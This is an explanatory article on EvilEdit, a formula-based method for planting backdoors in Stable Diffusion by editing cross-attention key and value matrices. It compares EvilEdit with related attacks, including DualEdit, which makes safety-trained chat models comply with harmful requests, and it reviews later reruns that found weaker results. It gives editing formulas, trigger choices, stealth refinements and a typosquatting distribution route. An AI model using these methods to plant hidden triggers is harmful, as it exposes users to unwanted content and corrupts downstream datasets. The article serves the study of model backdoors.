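# EvilEdit: planting backdoors in text-to-image models by editing their weights

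## What is a backdoor in an image generator, and what did one cost before EvilEdit?

EvilEdit is a method for planting a backdoor in a text-to-image diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, guided by a written prompt. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains something the attacker chose, here a word or phrase. Wang, Guo and colleagues presented the method in *EvilEdit* at the ACM Multimedia conference in October 2024, and tested it on Stable Diffusion, a model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download. Earlier attacks on Stable Diffusion retrained part of the model on prepared examples. EvilEdit instead uses a formula to compute new values for a small share of the weights, which the paper reports takes about one second.

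### How Stable Diffusion makes an image

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) set out the three-part design behind Stable Diffusion in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An autoencoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers and can expand the grid back into an image. The diffusion steps all take place on the small grid, which saves a great deal of computing. A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each into a vector. Together, these vectors are the text embedding, written c. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

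The third part is the denoising network, a U-Net. During training, it receives a noisy version of a real image and the caption, and its weights change until it predicts the noise well. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. The autoencoder then expands the result.

Without a prompt this process gives a random image. The text steers it through the cross-attention layers inside the denoising network. Each of them computes

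softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, with K = W_k c and V = W_v c.

The queries, Q, come from the unfinished image, with one vector for each location in the grid. The keys, K, and values, V, come from the text, with one of each per token. The projection matrices W_k and W_v are the weights that turn text embeddings into keys and values. A token's key determines where in the picture the token has influence, and its value determines what it contributes there. The layer takes the dot product of the query at each location with every key, divides by √d (d is the length of these vectors), and applies a softmax to turn the scores into positive attention weights that add up to one. The output at each location is the average of all the values, weighted by these attention weights. A token's attention map is the pattern of its attention weights across the picture.

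Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, drew such maps for Imagen, a Google model that also uses cross-attention. In a picture of a bear and a bird, the weights for "bear" were highest on the pixels that showed the bear. They then changed the prompt "lemon cake" to other kinds of cake. When they kept only the starting noise the same, the layout changed. When they also copied the attention maps from the first picture, the layout stayed and only the kind of cake changed.

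W_k and W_v act only on the text, so the same matrices are used for every picture and every denoising step. An attacker who edits them can change what the model draws for a word wherever it occurs, without touching the text encoder. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that the key and value matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.4's 16 cross-attention layers hold 2.2% of the denoising network's parameters.

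### Backdoor, trigger and target

Backdoors are older than image generators. For example, an attacker might train an image classifier to work normally unless a photograph has a small coloured patch in the corner, in which case it always outputs the same label. The patch is called the trigger and the label is the target. In a text-to-image model, the trigger is text and the target is whatever the attacker wants drawn. In the main EvilEdit experiments, the trigger is "beautiful cat" and the target is a zebra. When a prompt doesn't contain the trigger, the backdoored model should produce pictures as good as those from the clean model (the model before the attack). Otherwise users would notice the drop in quality and delete the backdoored model.

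Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model's structure and weights, which could be anyone if the model is openly released. The attacker downloads the model, edits it and uploads the result to a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face or Civitai. A look-alike account name can then attract victims. Their example is "runwaym1", which replaces the last letter of "runwayml", the account where users expect to find the official Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the digit one. The attacker can't see the victim's prompts or influence the victim's computer.

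Wang and colleagues name two harms. People may see violent or sexual images they did not ask for, or someone may train another system on the generated pictures and so teach it the wrong thing. In their example of the second harm, the trigger is "stop sign" and the target is a speed limit sign. A developer who adds generated pictures to a traffic-sign dataset without looking at them ends up with mislabelled signs. They show sample images but did not train a sign classifier on them, so the size of the damage is unknown. An ordinary phrase like this makes a dangerous trigger because the victim types it in the normal course of work, and the attacker need do nothing after uploading the model.

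### Three earlier attacks

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, put their backdoor in the text encoder. They made two copies of the clean encoder, froze one (the "teacher") and trained the other (the "student"). One term in the training objective moved the student's embedding of any caption with the trigger towards the teacher's embedding of the target text. A second term kept the student's embeddings of clean captions close to the teacher's. The attack doesn't change the denoising network, which receives the embedding of a different prompt when the trigger is present. In the example that gives the paper its name, the trigger is a Cyrillic "o", which looks just like the Latin letter. With the trigger, a prompt about boats on a lake produces an image of the singer Rick Astley. A second version of the attack keeps the subject of the image and adds an attribute,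 such as a black-and-white style.

Few people type a Cyrillic "o" into an English prompt by accident, so the attacker needs a way to insert it. Struppek and colleagues suggest a malicious tool that offers to improve users' prompts. Emojis, names and ordinary words also work as triggers.

In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Dong and colleagues (2023) objected that an attack on the text encoder does not affect the diffusion process, which limits its control over the image. Their own attack, BadT2I, retrains the denoising network. One form puts a fixed patch in the corner of the image, another adds a style, and a third replaces one object with another. The trigger is a zero-width space, which is invisible on screen but which the text encoder still processes.

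For the swap from dog to cat, Zhai and colleagues took 250 captioned pictures of each animal. In the cat captions, they replaced "cat" with "dog" and added the trigger. They then trained the network to predict, for each altered caption, the same noise that a frozen clean copy predicted for the original. They left the dog captions unchanged and used those pictures to preserve normal behaviour. The swap generalised beyond the training words, so a prompt for a puppy produced a kitten when it included the trigger. Training took 8,000 steps on four A100s, which are data-centre graphics processors. Besides the doctored download, they considered an attack in which a company hired to train a customer's model plants the backdoor.

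Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, needed far less data. Personalization methods teach a model a new object, such as the user's own dog, from a handful of photographs paired with a phrase. Huang and colleagues instead used a phrase that didn't match the photographs, training a model on four to six pictures of one particular Chow Chow under the phrase "beautiful car". The model then drew that dog whenever a prompt contained the phrase, but still drew normal cars for "car". This attack can therefore target a specific animal, whereas BadT2I can only make a model draw an unspecified cat.

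Huang and colleagues tried this with two personalization methods. Textual Inversion learns a new entry in the text encoder's dictionary and leaves the denoising network frozen, while DreamBooth retrains the denoising network. They recommend Textual Inversion and consider DreamBooth a poor attack because it damages the images produced from ordinary prompts. After the DreamBooth attack, a request for a plain backpack gave a recognisable backpack 9% of the time on average, compared with 98% in the clean model.

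### What the attacks cost

Wang and colleagues ran the public code of all three on a single A800, another data-centre processor, and set the costs beside their own.

| Attack | Part of the model it changes | Seconds | Samples | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling the Artist | Text encoder | 64 | 635,561 | 123 million |
| BadT2I | Denoising network | 43,962 | 500 | 860 million |
| Personalization | Denoising network | 144 | 6 | 860 million |
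| EvilEdit | Key and value matrices | 1 | 0 | 19.2 million |

The sample counts are hard to compare because the units differ. Rickrolling the Artist's 635,561 samples are lines of text from a public dataset, without images. BadT2I's 500 are captioned pictures, and Personalization's six are photographs of a single object. Rickrolling the Artist also doesn't need all its samples. Struppek and colleagues report that one backdoor takes about 100 seconds on an older V100 processor, in 100 steps that each use 128 clean and 64 poisoned captions, for a total of fewer than 20,000. The Personalization row appears to describe the DreamBooth version, which Huang and colleagues advise against, because Wang and colleagues name DreamBooth as their example and 860 million is the size of the whole denoising network.

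BadT2I takes a little over twelve hours, so EvilEdit's one second saves a lot of time. Compared with the other two methods, EvilEdit saves only a minute or two, which would hardly affect whether somebody carries out an attack. Those methods were already quick, but EvilEdit also removed the need to collect data or run training, and it changes far less of the model.

### Editing a model by formula

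The technique that made this possible originally had a benign purpose. A closed-form edit changes a model's weights using a formula, with no training. Orgad and colleagues introduced one for text-to-image models, called TIME, to change a model's defaults for details the prompt leaves out. For example, it can make Stable Diffusion draw blue roses instead of its usual red when the prompt doesn't specify a color.

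TIME takes a source prompt, "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, "a pack of blue roses". The text encoder lets neighbouring words colour one another, so the vector for "roses" in the second prompt already carries some of the blueness. Call the source vectors cᵢ and the matching destination vectors cᵢ*. For each old matrix W, TIME looks for the new matrix W′ that minimises

Σᵢ ‖W′cᵢ − Wcᵢ*‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖².

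The first term makes the new matrix give the same output for plain roses as the old one gave for blue roses. The second penalises any change to the matrix, and λ sets how heavily. This is a least-squares problem, so its exact minimum has a formula. Orgad and colleagues computed it for all the layers in about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

The edits spread to related words, which is partly intended. An edit that turns dogs green should also turn puppies green, but it should not change cats. On 104 test edits, 88% of images from the source prompt matched the destination, as did 69% of images from related prompts. For neighbouring prompts that should have stayed the same, the share of images that CLIP matched to the unedited description fell from 90% to 68%. This drop matters more to an attacker than to an honest editor, because a backdoor that also triggers on neighbouring words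 is easier to notice.

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) addressed the leakage. Its method, UCE, replaces the general penalty on change with a list of concepts whose keys and values should stay the same, and it handles many edits at once. To erase an artist's style, for example, UCE maps the name "Kelly McKernan" to the keys and values of the word "art", and the model no longer imitates McKernan. UCE could erase up to about 100 artists before image quality suffered, and quality collapsed at 500.

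The same kind of edit that makes a model draw "roses" as blue roses can also plant a backdoor, because the math works for any target. For example, it can make "beautiful cat" produce a zebra. Wang and colleagues cite both TIME and UCE as their inspiration.

### How researchers score an attack

Four measures recur in tests of EvilEdit and its rivals.

- The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images from triggered prompts that show the target according to a stated classifier; Wang and colleagues generate 1,000 images from "a photo of a" plus the trigger and sort them with a vision transformer, a standard type of image classifier.
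- The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), compares the mean and covariance of features that an image-recognition network extracts from generated and from real pictures, and a lower figure is better.
- LPIPS, from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), measures how different two images look by comparing their features inside a neural network; here the two images come from the clean and the backdoored model, with the same prompt and the same starting noise, and zero means no difference.
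- The CLIP score, which Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues proposed in *CLIPScore* (2021), is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for an image and its vector for a text, so a higher figure means a closer match. For triggered prompts the EvilEdit paper gives a formula that compares the image with the triggered prompt itself, but the clean model's very low score there (9.98, against 26.33 on ordinary prompts) makes sense only if the text was the target.

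## How does editing the weights plant a backdoor, in EvilEdit and in related attacks?

An attacker who picks "beautiful cat" as the trigger and a zebra as the target wants the prompt "a beautiful cat under a tree" to produce the picture that the clean model would draw for "a zebra under a tree". Wang and colleagues use a formula to achieve a narrower goal, which is to give the trigger the same keys and values as the target in the cross-attention layers. They expect the edited model to then produce the picture the attacker wants.

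### The formula

Let c_tr be the text encoder's vector for the trigger and c_ta its vector for the target. W is one of the clean model's projection matrices, and W* is the matrix that will replace it. EvilEdit takes over TIME's objective, with the trigger and target in place of the source and destination prompts, and picks the W* that minimises

‖W*c_tr − Wc_ta‖² + λ‖W* − W‖².

The first term brings W*c_tr, the edited model's key or value for "beautiful cat", close to Wc_ta, the clean model's key or value for "zebra". The second term penalizes changes to the matrix. Without it, many matrices would fit the trigger perfectly, including some that ruin all other words. Wang and colleagues set the penalty's weight, λ, to 1 by default.

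The exact minimum is

W* = (W c_ta c_trᵀ + λW)(c_tr c_trᵀ + λI)⁻¹,

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. EvilEdit applies the formula to every key and value matrix in the denoising network. The attacker needs only the old weights and two short phrases, which is why the attack uses no data. It is also fast because the vectors are short. Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder produces vectors of 768 numbers, so the matrix to invert has 768 rows and columns, a small job for any modern computer.

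The formula gives the optimal solution for the keys and values, but that doesn't guarantee anything about the generated images. To check whether matching the values also matches the images, Wang and colleagues made "cat" the trigger and "gun" the target, filled 80 prompt templates with each word, and plotted both the values from the first cross-attention layer and the generated images. After the edit, the points for "cat" lay among the points for "gun" in both plots. This supports a link between values and images, though only for one pair of words and one layer.

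### What the edit does to other words

Subtracting W from the solution shows what the edit adds to the old matrix. For a single trigger vector, the change is

W* − W = W(c_ta − c_tr)c_trᵀ / (‖c_tr‖² + λ).

This matrix has rank one, meaning that it is a single column multiplied by a single row. The row, c_trᵀ, measures how much an incoming word vector overlaps with the trigger (their dot product). The column, W(c_ta − c_tr), points from the trigger's old key or value to the target's. For any word vector x, the edit therefore adds

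[(c_tr · x) / (‖c_tr‖² + λ)] × W(c_ta − c_tr).

The edit moves each word along the same line by an amount proportional to its overlap with the trigger, so only words with no overlap stay where they were.

In a toy example with two-dimensional vectors, let W = I, so the clean model leaves each vector unchanged, and let c_tr = (1, 0), c_ta = (0, 1) and λ = 1. The trigger's overlap with itself is 1, and dividing by λ + 1 = 2 gives 0.5, so its projection moves halfway to the target, from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). A related word with the vector (0.6, 0.8) has an overlap of 0.6 with the trigger. Its projection therefore moves by 0.6/2 = 0.3 of the difference between target and trigger, to (0.3, 1.1), although the attacker didn't intend to change it.

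The trigger gets only halfway because the toy vectors are short compared with λ. If the trigger's squared length were 99, the same λ would take it 99% of the way. A related word whose vector had the same length as the trigger's, and the same angle to it as before, would then move by 59% of the difference instead of 30%. In both cases the related word moves 0.6 times as far as the trigger, and changing λ doesn't alter that ratio. Raising λ therefore weakens the backdoor and the side effects together, without making the backdoor more selective.

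A real phrase gives several vectors, one for each token. The formula sums over them, so the rank of the change can be as high as the number of tokens. The edit can also have side effects on any other word whose vector overlaps with one of these.

### Protecting the trigger's own words

When the trigger is a phrase, the words inside it are the most likely to set off the backdoor by accident. The vector for "cat" changes somewhat after "beautiful", so the phrase can act as a trigger separately from the word, but the two vectors still overlap. Wang and colleagues edited a model to draw a gun for "beautiful cat" and found that "cat" alone, or "beautiful" in "a beautiful flower", could also set off the backdoor.

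Their remedy is the protected whitelist, a list of the trigger's individual words. Write pᵢ for the vector of each word on its own. The objective becomes

‖W*c_tr − Wc_ta‖² + Σᵢ‖W*pᵢ − Wpᵢ‖² + λ‖W* − W‖²,

where the sum penalises any change in the keys and values of the listed words. There is again an exact solution:

W* = (W c_ta c_trᵀ + Σᵢ W pᵢpᵢᵀ + λW)(c_tr c_trᵀ + Σᵢ pᵢpᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

In the toy example, protecting the related word (0.6, 0.8) cuts its shift from 0.30 to about 0.16, while the trigger's shift falls only from 0.50 to about 0.45. So the whitelist, unlike λ, makes the edit more selective. The related word still moves because the whitelist is one of three penalties balanced in the formula, rather than a strict rule.

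A smaller λ would enforce the whitelist more strictly. As λ approaches zero in the toy example, the trigger reaches the target and the protected word doesn't move. But words that aren't on the whitelist can move as a result. The plain edit doesn't move the vector (0, 1), because it has no overlap with the trigger. With the whitelist, it moves by about 0.13 in the opposite direction when λ is 1, and by 0.75 as λ approaches zero. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a very small λ ruins the model's ordinary pictures.

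With the whitelist in place, the edited model drew a normal cat and a normal flower in sample images, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often this holds. The whitelist contains only the trigger's own words, not "kitten", "dog" or "lovely cat". A one-word trigger has an empty whitelist, so if the trigger is "cat", only the general penalty on change protects related words. An attacker could add more words, as UCE's users can, since each one adds a term to the sums.

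### Using a picture as the target

Some targets, such as a particular photograph, are hard to describe in words. For these, Wang and colleagues offer a variant called EvilEditVTA. It first uses Textual Inversion, the personalization method from the earlier attack by Huang and colleagues, to search for a text vector that makes the frozen model reproduce the chosen picture. That vector then serves as c_ta, and the rest of the attack is the same.

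The search uses optimisation and adds about 301 seconds to the attack, which makes this variant slower than the Personalization attack. Wang and colleagues count zero training samples for it too, but it still needs the target picture.

### Attacks that edit other weights

Earlier in 2024, before EvilEdit, *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) used model editing to plant backdoors in language models. Kangjie Chen and Tianwei Zhang worked on both papers. *DualEdit* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) attacked chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. *TWIST* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attacked Stable Diffusion, like EvilEdit, but edited its text encoder. *Backdoor in Seconds* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) attacked models that take pictures as input.

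| Attack | Models attacked | What it changes | Data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | Stable Diffusion | Key and value matrices in the denoising network | None | 1 second |
| BadEdit | GPT-2-XL, GPT-J | MLP weights in three layers | 15 examples | 2 to 6 minutes |
| DualEdit | Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 | One MLP matrix | About 10 prompts | About 1 minute |
| TWIST | Stable Diffusion, FLUX.1 | One MLP layer in the text encoder | None | 25 seconds |
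| Backdoor in Seconds | ViT, CLIP, BLIP, Stable Diffusion Image Variations | Adds a lookup table after the image encoder | A trigger patch and a target image | Seconds |

MLP layers are the parts of a language model or text encoder that process each token separately, between the attention layers. Researchers who edit language models treat these layers as a memory in which a key retrieves a value. For example, the model's internal vector for "CEO of Apple" is a key that retrieves "Tim Cook". These keys and values are different from the ones in cross-attention. An editor can change one such fact using a single key.

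The BadEdit paper explains that a trigger is harder because it has to work in any sentence and its internal vector changes with the words around it. BadEdit therefore takes a separate key from each of its example texts. DualEdit averages the trigger's vector over about ten prompts, and TWIST averages over a range of contexts. EvilEdit uses the trigger phrase alone. Wang and colleagues consider varied contexts unnecessary because, in the pictures they show, the backdoor works wherever the trigger appears in the prompt.

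The rank-one formula suggests that the backdoor may be weaker in long prompts. There, the vectors for "beautiful cat" differ more from the ones in the formula, and if they overlap less with c_tr, the edit moves them less far towards the target. Wang and colleagues measure success with "a photo of a beautiful cat", a short prompt that adds little context, so their test is easy in this respect. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, train the same matrices on many phrasings of one scene, so that the trigger is a meaning instead of a fixed phrase.

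#### Language models

BadEdit's trigger is a rare string, "tq", which makes the edited model label any film review negative or any news story as sport. Across four tasks, with no worked examples in the prompt, the attack succeeded on 96% to 100% of triggered inputs. Ordinary retraining of GPT-2-XL on the same 15 examples succeeded on 74% of triggered film reviews, and it cut the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test by a quarter. BadEdit lowered that score only from 44.5% to 44.3%.

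GPT-2-XL's accuracy on clean film reviews also stayed at 57.8%, but this is weak evidence that the edit did no harm, because guessing between the two labels would score about 50%. A better test is accuracy with worked examples in the prompt, where the edited model matched the clean model's 86.1%. After retraining on the full set of clean reviews, the backdoor still worked every time in GPT-2-XL and 89% of the time in GPT-J.

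Like the Cyrillic "o" in Rickrolling the Artist, "tq" seldom appears by accident, so somebody has to insert it into the prompt.

BadEdit only has to make a model produce a label or a short answer. A chat model that refuses harmful requests is harder to attack, because the backdoor has to keep it complying for a whole reply. Jiang and colleagues found that models edited with earlier methods often began with a word like "Sure" and then refused partway through. To prevent this, DualEdit makes words of agreement more likely and words of refusal less likely in the same edit.

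On three models and three sets of harmful requests, DualEdit succeeded on 59% to 88% of triggered prompts, compared with 46% to 67% for BadEdit. Jiang and colleagues describe DualEdit as the best method on every model and dataset, but on one set of requests to Llama 3.1 it reached 59%, while MEMIT, an older method for editing facts, reached 61%. Between 18% and 54% of DualEdit's replies still went back to refusing. The edit also did some damage to ordinary abilities. Qwen2.5's scores fell by an average of 3 points across seven standard tests, and the largest drop was 7 points.

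#### Other parts of an image model

TWIST makes a rank-one change, as EvilEdit does for a single trigger vector, but it edits the text encoder instead of the denoising network. The edited encoder turns a prompt about a dog into roughly the embedding of a prompt about a cat, so the denoising network draws a cat even though its key and value matrices are unchanged. Inspecting only the denoising network would therefore not reveal the attack. TWIST changes 2.36 million weights, about an eighth as many as EvilEdit. Li and colleagues call it training-free, although it runs up to 100 optimisation steps to find the change.

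Tests of TWIST used 50 prompt templates with ten images for each, and an image classifier found the target in 91% of the images on average. For the swap from dog to cat, the rate was between 95% and 100% on four versions of Stable Diffusion and on FLUX.1, which uses a different text encoder. Editing the seventh layer of the encoder worked best, and editing layers near either end worked much worse. BadEdit showed a similar pattern in GPT-2-XL, where edits to the middle layers worked best.

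People download text encoders separately from the rest of an image model, and the most popular one on Civitai had about 115,000 downloads when Li and colleagues checked. Users also add small sets of extra weights, called LoRAs, to customise a model's style or subject. TWIST's success rate averaged 88% across five LoRAs unrelated to the target. The average was 64% across five LoRAs about dogs, which the trigger word refers to, and one of those stopped the backdoor completely.

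*Backdoor in Seconds* is only loosely related to these attacks, because it doesn't change the existing weights. Guo and colleagues add a lookup table after the part of the model that converts a picture into vectors. If a particular patch of the picture matches the stored trigger, such as a grey square in the corner, the table replaces the vectors for the whole picture with those of a target image.

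The attack succeeded on every triggered picture given to the classifiers ViT and CLIP. The grey square did not reduce accuracy on clean pictures, but a white square reduced it by up to 2 points because some ordinary photographs already have a white corner. The captioning model BLIP described triggered pictures as "a cat laying on a couch". Guo and colleagues also attacked a version of Stable Diffusion that makes variations of an input picture, so the result has little bearing on written triggers. For this model, they give only sample images and plots of the images' embeddings. The lookup table is a new component, which a user could notice by comparing the model's structure with the original, whereas EvilEdit changes only the numbers inside existing matrices.

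An attacker may not need a purpose-built formula. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026), general-purpose language models planted backdoors in small neural networks by editing the weights directly from a written instruction, without task data or training.

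## Does EvilEdit work as well as its authors reported?

EvilEdit's backdoor worked every time in the one later test that used the same kind of short prompt as Wang and colleagues, which matches the result they reported. Later groups measured success rates from 82% down to almost zero with other prompts, triggers and targets.

### The original test

Wang and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion 1.5 so that "beautiful cat" would produce a zebra, then generated 1,000 images from the prompt "a photo of a beautiful cat". A vision transformer (ViT) classifier labeled every image a zebra. In the same test, Rickrolling the Artist succeeded 98.4% of the time, Personalization 69.8% and BadT2I 47.5%. EvilEditVTA, the variant that takes a picture as its target, also reached 100%.

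The edit had little effect on ordinary prompts. On 10,000 captions from MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with written descriptions, the edited model's FID was 16.29, compared with 16.16 for the clean model, and its CLIP score was 26.31, compared with 26.33. Its LPIPS was 0.16, lower than for any of the three older attacks. Because this is above zero, the edited model produces slightly different pictures even without the trigger, as the rank-one formula predicts for words that overlap with the trigger.

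These averages could miss damage to prompts similar to the trigger, because few COCO captions mention cats. If "kitten" also produced zebras, the FID would hardly change. *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows one such case, where the edited model still drew a zebra after "beautiful cat" was changed to "pretty neko" ("neko" is Japanese for cat).

Wang and colleagues also planted five backdoors in one model: "mb pen" for a llama, "mb cup" for a flamingo, "bb car" for a lemon, "tq dog" for a zebra and "cf cat" for a banana. The success rate was still 99.5%. Each added backdoor moved the model's ordinary pictures further from the clean model's. Wang and colleagues warn that enough backdoors would make the model unusable, but they don't say how many.

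They then varied λ, the penalty on changing the weights, from 0.001 to 1,000. The success rate stayed fairly stable, which fits the rank-one formula, in which λ hardly affects the trigger while λ is small compared with the squared length of the trigger's vector. At 0.001, however, the model could no longer draw ordinary prompts properly. An attacker therefore doesn't need to choose λ precisely, as long as it isn't tiny.

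Wang and colleagues write that the backdoor works wherever the trigger appears in the prompt, which goes beyond what these numbers show. Their evidence is a set of example images, from prompts such as "a beautiful cat sits on a bench under a tree". In every example, the trigger is the subject of the picture and comes at or near the start of the prompt. They did not measure a success rate for any other position.

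### Lower scores with other triggers and prompts

A February 2025 benchmark of backdoor attacks tested EvilEdit with a dog-to-cat swap. A ViT classifier found the target in 37.1% of the images, while GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, found it in 61.1%. The images kept 85.25% of the rest of the prompt's content. The edit was still fast, taking 16.59 seconds instead of the reported one second.

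The choice of scorer alone made a difference of 24 percentage points here. This may be because ImageNet, the dataset behind many image classifiers, has a single class for zebras but several for domestic cats, including tabby and Siamese. A test that accepts only one of these classes would count some correct cats as failures. But TWIST nearly always succeeded on the same swap when scored by an image classifier, so a dog-to-cat backdoor can score well. Even the figure measured with GPT-4o is far below the 100% that Wang and colleagues measured for zebras.

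Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *REDEditing*, kept the zebra and the ViT classifier but changed the trigger to the single word "cat". They put it in 100 varied prompts, such as "a man feeds a cat", and generated ten images for each. In their main comparison, which used Stable Diffusion 2.1, EvilEdit succeeded on 82.0% of the images. The table compares their results with the original ones.

| Model or attack | Success, original test (%) | Success, 2025 rerun (%) | FID, original test | FID, 2025 rerun |
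|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0 | 0 | 16.16 | 19.47 |
| Rickrolling the Artist | 98.4 | 80.4 | 17.11 | 30.11 |
| BadT2I | 47.5 | 42.6 | 16.52 | 46.52 |
| Personalization | 69.8 | 61.1 | 21.06 | 41.15 |
| EvilEdit | 100 | 82.0 | 16.29 | 45.48 |
| REDEditing | – | 91.3 | – | 25.34 |

EvilEdit still had the highest success rate in the rerun, but all four attacks did worse, and Rickrolling the Artist lost as many points as EvilEdit. This suggests that the varied prompts made the test harder for every attack. The scoring may also have contributed, because the classifier gives each picture only one label, which may not be "zebra" when the picture also shows a man. Guo and colleagues list 100% as the ideal, but they don't report how often the clean model passes when the prompt asks for a zebra directly.

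The model version probably mattered less. Guo and colleagues' own attack had a success rate between 89.4% and 91.5% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, but they did not test EvilEdit on all three.

A one-word trigger has no protected whitelist, which could help explain the damage to other pictures. But this can't easily explain the lower success rate, because the whitelist in EvilEdit's formula slightly weakens the trigger's effect, so leaving it out should make the backdoor stronger.

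The larger difference between the two papers' results is in that damage. EvilEdit raised the FID by 0.13 in the original test and by 26 in the rerun. A missing whitelist can't fully explain the gap, because BadT2I has no whitelist in either test and its FID also rose far more in the rerun.

Another result in the *REDEditing* paper makes its FID figures hard to interpret. When Guo and colleagues applied their own edit to every cross-attention layer, the FID was 25.34, but when they edited only the first and left the rest of the model unchanged, it was 136.75. They explain that the unedited layers mix the clean concept with the backdoor and produce meaningless images. That would spoil pictures from prompts with the trigger, but they describe the FID as a measure of prompts without it. If the calculation did include some triggered pictures, EvilEdit's FID of 45.48 would overstate its damage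 to ordinary ones. Their LPIPS of 0.40 for EvilEdit has a similar problem, because they describe comparing the clean and edited models on prompts with the trigger, where a working backdoor ought to change the picture.

In a third measurement, Chew and colleagues found that their two EvilEdit models had FIDs of 23.66 and 24.04 on COCO captions, close to the 23.38 for Rickrolling the Artist. They give no figure for the clean model, but if EvilEdit did as much damage as the rerun suggests, it should have scored clearly worse than Rickrolling the Artist.

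The original test and the rerun come from papers that each introduce a new attack, so the researchers had a reason to make older attacks look weaker. In each paper, the new attack has the highest success rate.

### How REDEditing tries to improve on EvilEdit

Guo and colleagues criticize EvilEdit for treating an object as if the model stored it separately from everything else. If the edit replaces a cat with a zebra, the prompt "a man feeds a cat" may put the zebra in a scene that still suits a cat, so the picture looks wrong. Their method, REDEditing, changes related attributes along with the object. For example, it also replaces the cat's diet of fish with the zebra's diet of grass.

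A language model, DeepSeek, suggests the pairs, and CLIP's text encoder helps to select those that matter for a picture. The attacker uses up to 20 of them. Write tₖ for the vectors of the trigger with its attributes and bₖ for the matching vectors of the target. In simplified form, REDEditing looks for the matrix W* that minimises

Σₖ‖W*tₖ − Wbₖ‖² + Σₖ‖W*bₖ − Wbₖ‖².

The first sum is EvilEdit's alignment term, extended to many pairs. The second keeps the target's own keys and values unchanged, so that a prompt for a zebra still produces a normal zebra. A scaling factor balances the two parts of the solution, because phrases of different lengths would otherwise be weighted differently. A final one-line code adjustment is meant to push the trigger's new keys and values away from its old ones.

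Guo and colleagues added these parts one at a time to their EvilEdit baseline:

| Version | Success (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | 82.0 | 45.48 |
| With paired attributes and a protected target | 86.6 | 33.29 |
| With the scaling factor as well | 88.1 | 30.77 |
| With the final adjustment as well | 91.3 | 25.34 |

The first step brought the largest improvement in both columns. But it added both the paired attributes and the protection of the target, so the figures don't show how much the attributes contributed.

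Neither column measures whether the man is feeding the zebra something sensible. The CLIP score comes closer because it compares each picture with the full prompt for a zebra. REDEditing scored 29.62 and EvilEdit 23.02. Guo and colleagues' only other evidence that REDEditing's scenes look more natural is sample images. They also write that REDEditing changes the clean model's FID by less than 1.3%, but they report it rising from 19.47 to 25.34, or about 30%.

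On SDXL, a larger and later model in the Stable Diffusion family, REDEditing succeeded 84.6% of the time but had an FID of 92.07. Guo and colleagues suggest that SDXL's stricter filtering of unsafe training images affected the results, which is an odd explanation because the test swapped a cat and a zebra, and neither is unsafe content. They don't report the clean SDXL model's FID, so it isn't clear how much of the 92.07 comes from the edit. LPIPS was lower on SDXL than on any of the other versions, which suggests that the edit didn't do severe damage.

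### Does the backdoor survive a longer prompt?

Chew and colleagues reported the lowest success rates. Before trying their defence, they tested four attacks on short and long prompts. The short prompts were "a photo of" followed by the trigger. For the long ones, they added the trigger to the end of 100 COCO captions, as in "Man in a park taking a picture with his phone. beautiful car". They used CLIP and GPT-4o separately to check whether the target was in the picture.

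| Attack | Trigger | Short: CLIP / GPT-4o (%) | Long: CLIP / GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | "beautiful cat" | 100 / 100 | 2 / 5 |
| EvilEdit | "mb pen" | 100 / 100 | 0 / 1 |
| Personalization (Textual Inversion) | "beautiful car" | 100 / 100 | 30 / 42 |
| Rickrolling the Artist | An Armenian letter that looks like "o" | 100 / 99 | 67 / 59 |
| VillanDiffusion | "latte coffee" | 97 / 100 | 100 / 97 |

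VillanDiffusion is an attack that plants its backdoor in a LoRA. The scorer matters little for EvilEdit here, since CLIP and GPT-4o almost agree.

Chew and colleagues attribute the drop to the trigger getting less attention in longer prompts. If M tokens share the attention at a location equally, the trigger gets 1/M of it. This may be part of the explanation, but the attention maps from Hertz and colleagues show that tokens don't share attention equally. Stable Diffusion also pads every prompt to 77 tokens, so a longer caption replaces padding without adding tokens. And VillanDiffusion showed almost no drop, even though its trigger, "latte coffee", shared the prompt with just as many other words.

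Another possible explanation lies in the text encoder. In CLIP, a token's vector depends on the words before it but not on those after it. In "a beautiful cat sits on a bench under a tree", nothing after "cat" can change the trigger's vectors, so they stay close to the ones in EvilEdit's formula however long the prompt is. A whole caption placed before the trigger can change its vectors and so weaken the backdoor. This would fit both the example images from Wang and colleagues and the failures that Chew and colleagues found. Neither group tested this by comparing the same trigger at the start and at the end of the same captions.

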